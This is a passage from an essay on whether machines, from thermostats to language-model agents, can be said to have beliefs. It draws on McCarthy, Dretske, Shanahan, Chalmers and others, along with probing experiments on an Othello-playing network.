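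| | Wall thermostat | Office photocopier | Learning thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of belief-like states** | Two or three | Dozens, about trays, covers, sheets and settings | Hundreds, mostly a weekly timetable | One exact position, plus millions it considers before a move | Very many, with no agreed way to count them |
| **Inference among them** | None | Fixed, such as from a signal and a time to a jam | Simple, such as from past warming times to when to start | Very long chains, all about chess | Across most subjects, with occasional bad mistakes |
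| **Error correction** | Corrects the room, not its own reading | Corrects its roller temperature; stops for late paper | Corrects the room, and its timetable when people override it | Drops a move when a deeper search finds a good reply | Tests its work, reads error messages and tries again, but misses some errors |
| **Learning** | None | Almost none | Continues while in use | Often extensive before use, usually little during play | Mostly before use; can keep notes during and between jobs |
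| **Information about itself** | None | A good deal, about doors, toner and faults | Some, such as how quickly it can warm the house | Very little beyond its clock and settings | Can read its own notes and instructions; unreliable about its inner workings |

One machine clearly ranks above another only if it does at least as well in every row. The wall thermostat comes last or equal last throughout, and the agent does best in most rows, so the table gives a rough order at the two ends. The machines in between can't be ranked this way. The chess program reasons far better than the photocopier but has much less information about its own condition. The learning thermostat keeps learning from its users, which most chess programs don't do, but it can't look ten moves ahead. We could rank these machines only by deciding how much each row counts, and we can't work that out from the machines themselves.

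The last row also combines different things. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy divides human self-consciousness into knowing facts about one's own body, observing one's own mental processes and having beliefs and wants about them, and knowing facts about oneself as one believer among others. He thinks some of this is easy to program and calls many programs partially self-conscious. A copier that registers an open door has information about its own body, but it can't check whether its belief about the door is a good one. An agent can find a mistake in its notes by rereading them, which is closer to observing its own reasoning, though the notes may omit much of what produced its answer.

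### Grandpa and the smart thermostat

In 1983 McCarthy imagined a climate controller that would know everyone in the family and what they liked. It belongs somewhere between the learning thermostat and the agent. When several people were in the room, it would compromise, favouring whoever had most recently had to put up with the wrong climate. McCarthy joked that the manufacturer's psychologists might then add a formula for social rank, based on how loudly people talk.

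He expected something like this in ten or twenty years. Nest's learning thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, did some of it. It built a schedule from the times when people turned the dial, and used a motion sensor to estimate whether anyone was home. Other models have sensors in several rooms or use the location of people's phones. But these thermostats generally set a temperature for a room or a household, and they don't compare one person's discomfort with another's.

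Suppose Grandpa visits for two weeks and turns the heat up at seven every morning. After he leaves, a learning thermostat may go on heating the house at seven. With McCarthy's controller, you could fix this by telling it that Grandpa had gone. That wouldn't work on a real learning thermostat, which has no information about Grandpa. "It thinks Grandpa is still here" is therefore a worse description than "It thinks we like it hot at seven", because only the second suggests the right fix, turning the heat down for a few mornings.

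McCarthy lists a stuck valve among the possible faults and says the controller "should complain" about it. Some thermostats now send an alert if the furnace has been running and the room hasn't warmed up, which his own heating system couldn't do in the 1970s. But it is hard to point to any one improvement that changes what kind of thing a thermostat is.

Learning might be such a change, since Dretske makes it a condition of belief. The setting for seven o'clock came to control the furnace because of what people did in that house, rather than because an engineer chose it. Engineers did, however, choose what the device would learn from and what it would do with the result. Dretske's followers would have to decide whether that matters, given that natural selection largely determined the same things for the jay.

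### Whether language models have beliefs

Language models raise the question more sharply because, unlike thermostats, they can answer questions in ordinary language. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns against taking these answers at face value. Someone who asks a model which country lies south of Rwanda may get the answer "Burundi". Shanahan says the model has worked out which words are likely to follow, and that knowing this isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He accepts everyday remarks about what a phone or a watch thinks as useful shorthand, but he worries that people stop noticing it is shorthand when they talk about language models.

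Shanahan holds that to have beliefs about the world in the full sense, a thing must be able to update them in light of evidence from it. This condition is meant to capture the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which a thermostat lacks because it can't compare its reading with anything else. Its state does change with the room temperature, so it might otherwise meet the condition. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from the larger system around it. An agent that looks up a claim, finds that it was wrong and changes its answer comes closer to meeting his condition than the models he was writing about.

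Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question into whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act on those representations. They answer yes to the first and say that the evidence on the second is inconclusive.

An experiment on a small network gives an example of evidence for internal representations. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues trained a network of the kind used in language models to predict the next move in the board game Othello, using lists of moves from about 20 million computer-generated games. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The network was not given the board or the rules. After training, about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves, compared with about 93% before.

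The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They trained a second, smaller program, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's activity to correspond to a different board, for example one on which a black disc had become white. If the network used this information, its predictions should fit the altered board. In 1,000 test cases, its predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when its activity was left unchanged.

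This is good evidence that the network uses an internal record of the board. But a thermostat passes a simple version of the same test. Its strip carries information about the temperature, and if someone bends the strip by hand, the furnace responds as if the room's temperature had changed. The network, unlike the thermostat with its one state and one effect, has to use many states together, because whether a move is legal in Othello depends on many squares at once.

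The experiment's original probes worked well only if they were fairly complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a much simpler probe worked if it looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Both descriptions fit what happens on the board, just as the strip table and the contact table both fit the thermostat, but "mine" and "theirs" turned out to be much closer to how the network stores the information. That gives researchers a reason to prefer that description, while no one has a similar reason to prefer either of the thermostat's tables.

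Doing the same for beliefs about the world at large is harder. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes meant to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. Probes that did well on the kind of sentence used to train them did badly when the researchers added "not". They had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself.

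In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, and argue that these are literally true. They think it is a mistake to start from a system's internal workings. They argue that answering a question generally involves knowing something, that knowing involves believing, and that acting involves intending. They conclude that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but leave aside whether the models are conscious.

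Nobody observes a thermostat answering questions, so this argument doesn't obviously show that a thermostat knows anything. The photocopier is a harder case, because "The copier told me there was a jam" is as ordinary as "ChatGPT told me the answer", and telling someone something also seems to involve knowing it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a language model, unlike a copier, can answer follow-up questions, explain itself and withdraw what it said. This is a good reply, but the argument then depends on the rich connections among the model's abilities and not just on the initial observation.

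In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers makes the more cautious proposal that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it really has one. This lets people describe what a model quasi-believes without first settling whether it has a mind. A thermostat seems to qualify too, since we can interpret it as believing that the room is too cold, unless the method of interpretation requires more than a couple of states. This isn't a problem for Chalmers, because saying that a thermostat has quasi-beliefs doesn't commit him to saying that it really believes anything.

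In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers sets researchers the task of "thought logging", or keeping a record of what an AI system believes and wants as it works. A complete log for the thermostat with the eighty-minute cycle would have 36 entries a day, alternating between "too cold" and "too hot", and would match a log of when its contact opened and closed. For a language model, we could learn a great deal from such a log that we can't get from a list of the network's internal values. As McCarthy said, the difference is one of usefulness. The thermostat has a simpler description that makes talk of belief unnecessary, but nobody has such a description for a language model.

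Pelczar doesn't go as far as Cappelen and Dever. He doesn't think anyone can yet judge that existing language models are cognitive agents, but he thinks that, given his arguments, we must take the possibility seriously. He holds that systems whose outputs depend on their inputs in similar ways have correspondingly similar mental states, if they have any. A language model's answers depend on its questions in some of the ways that a person's do, at least in conversation. A thermostat's output depends on its input in almost none of the ways that a person's behaviour depends on what she senses, so the principle gives us hardly any reason to credit it with a belief.
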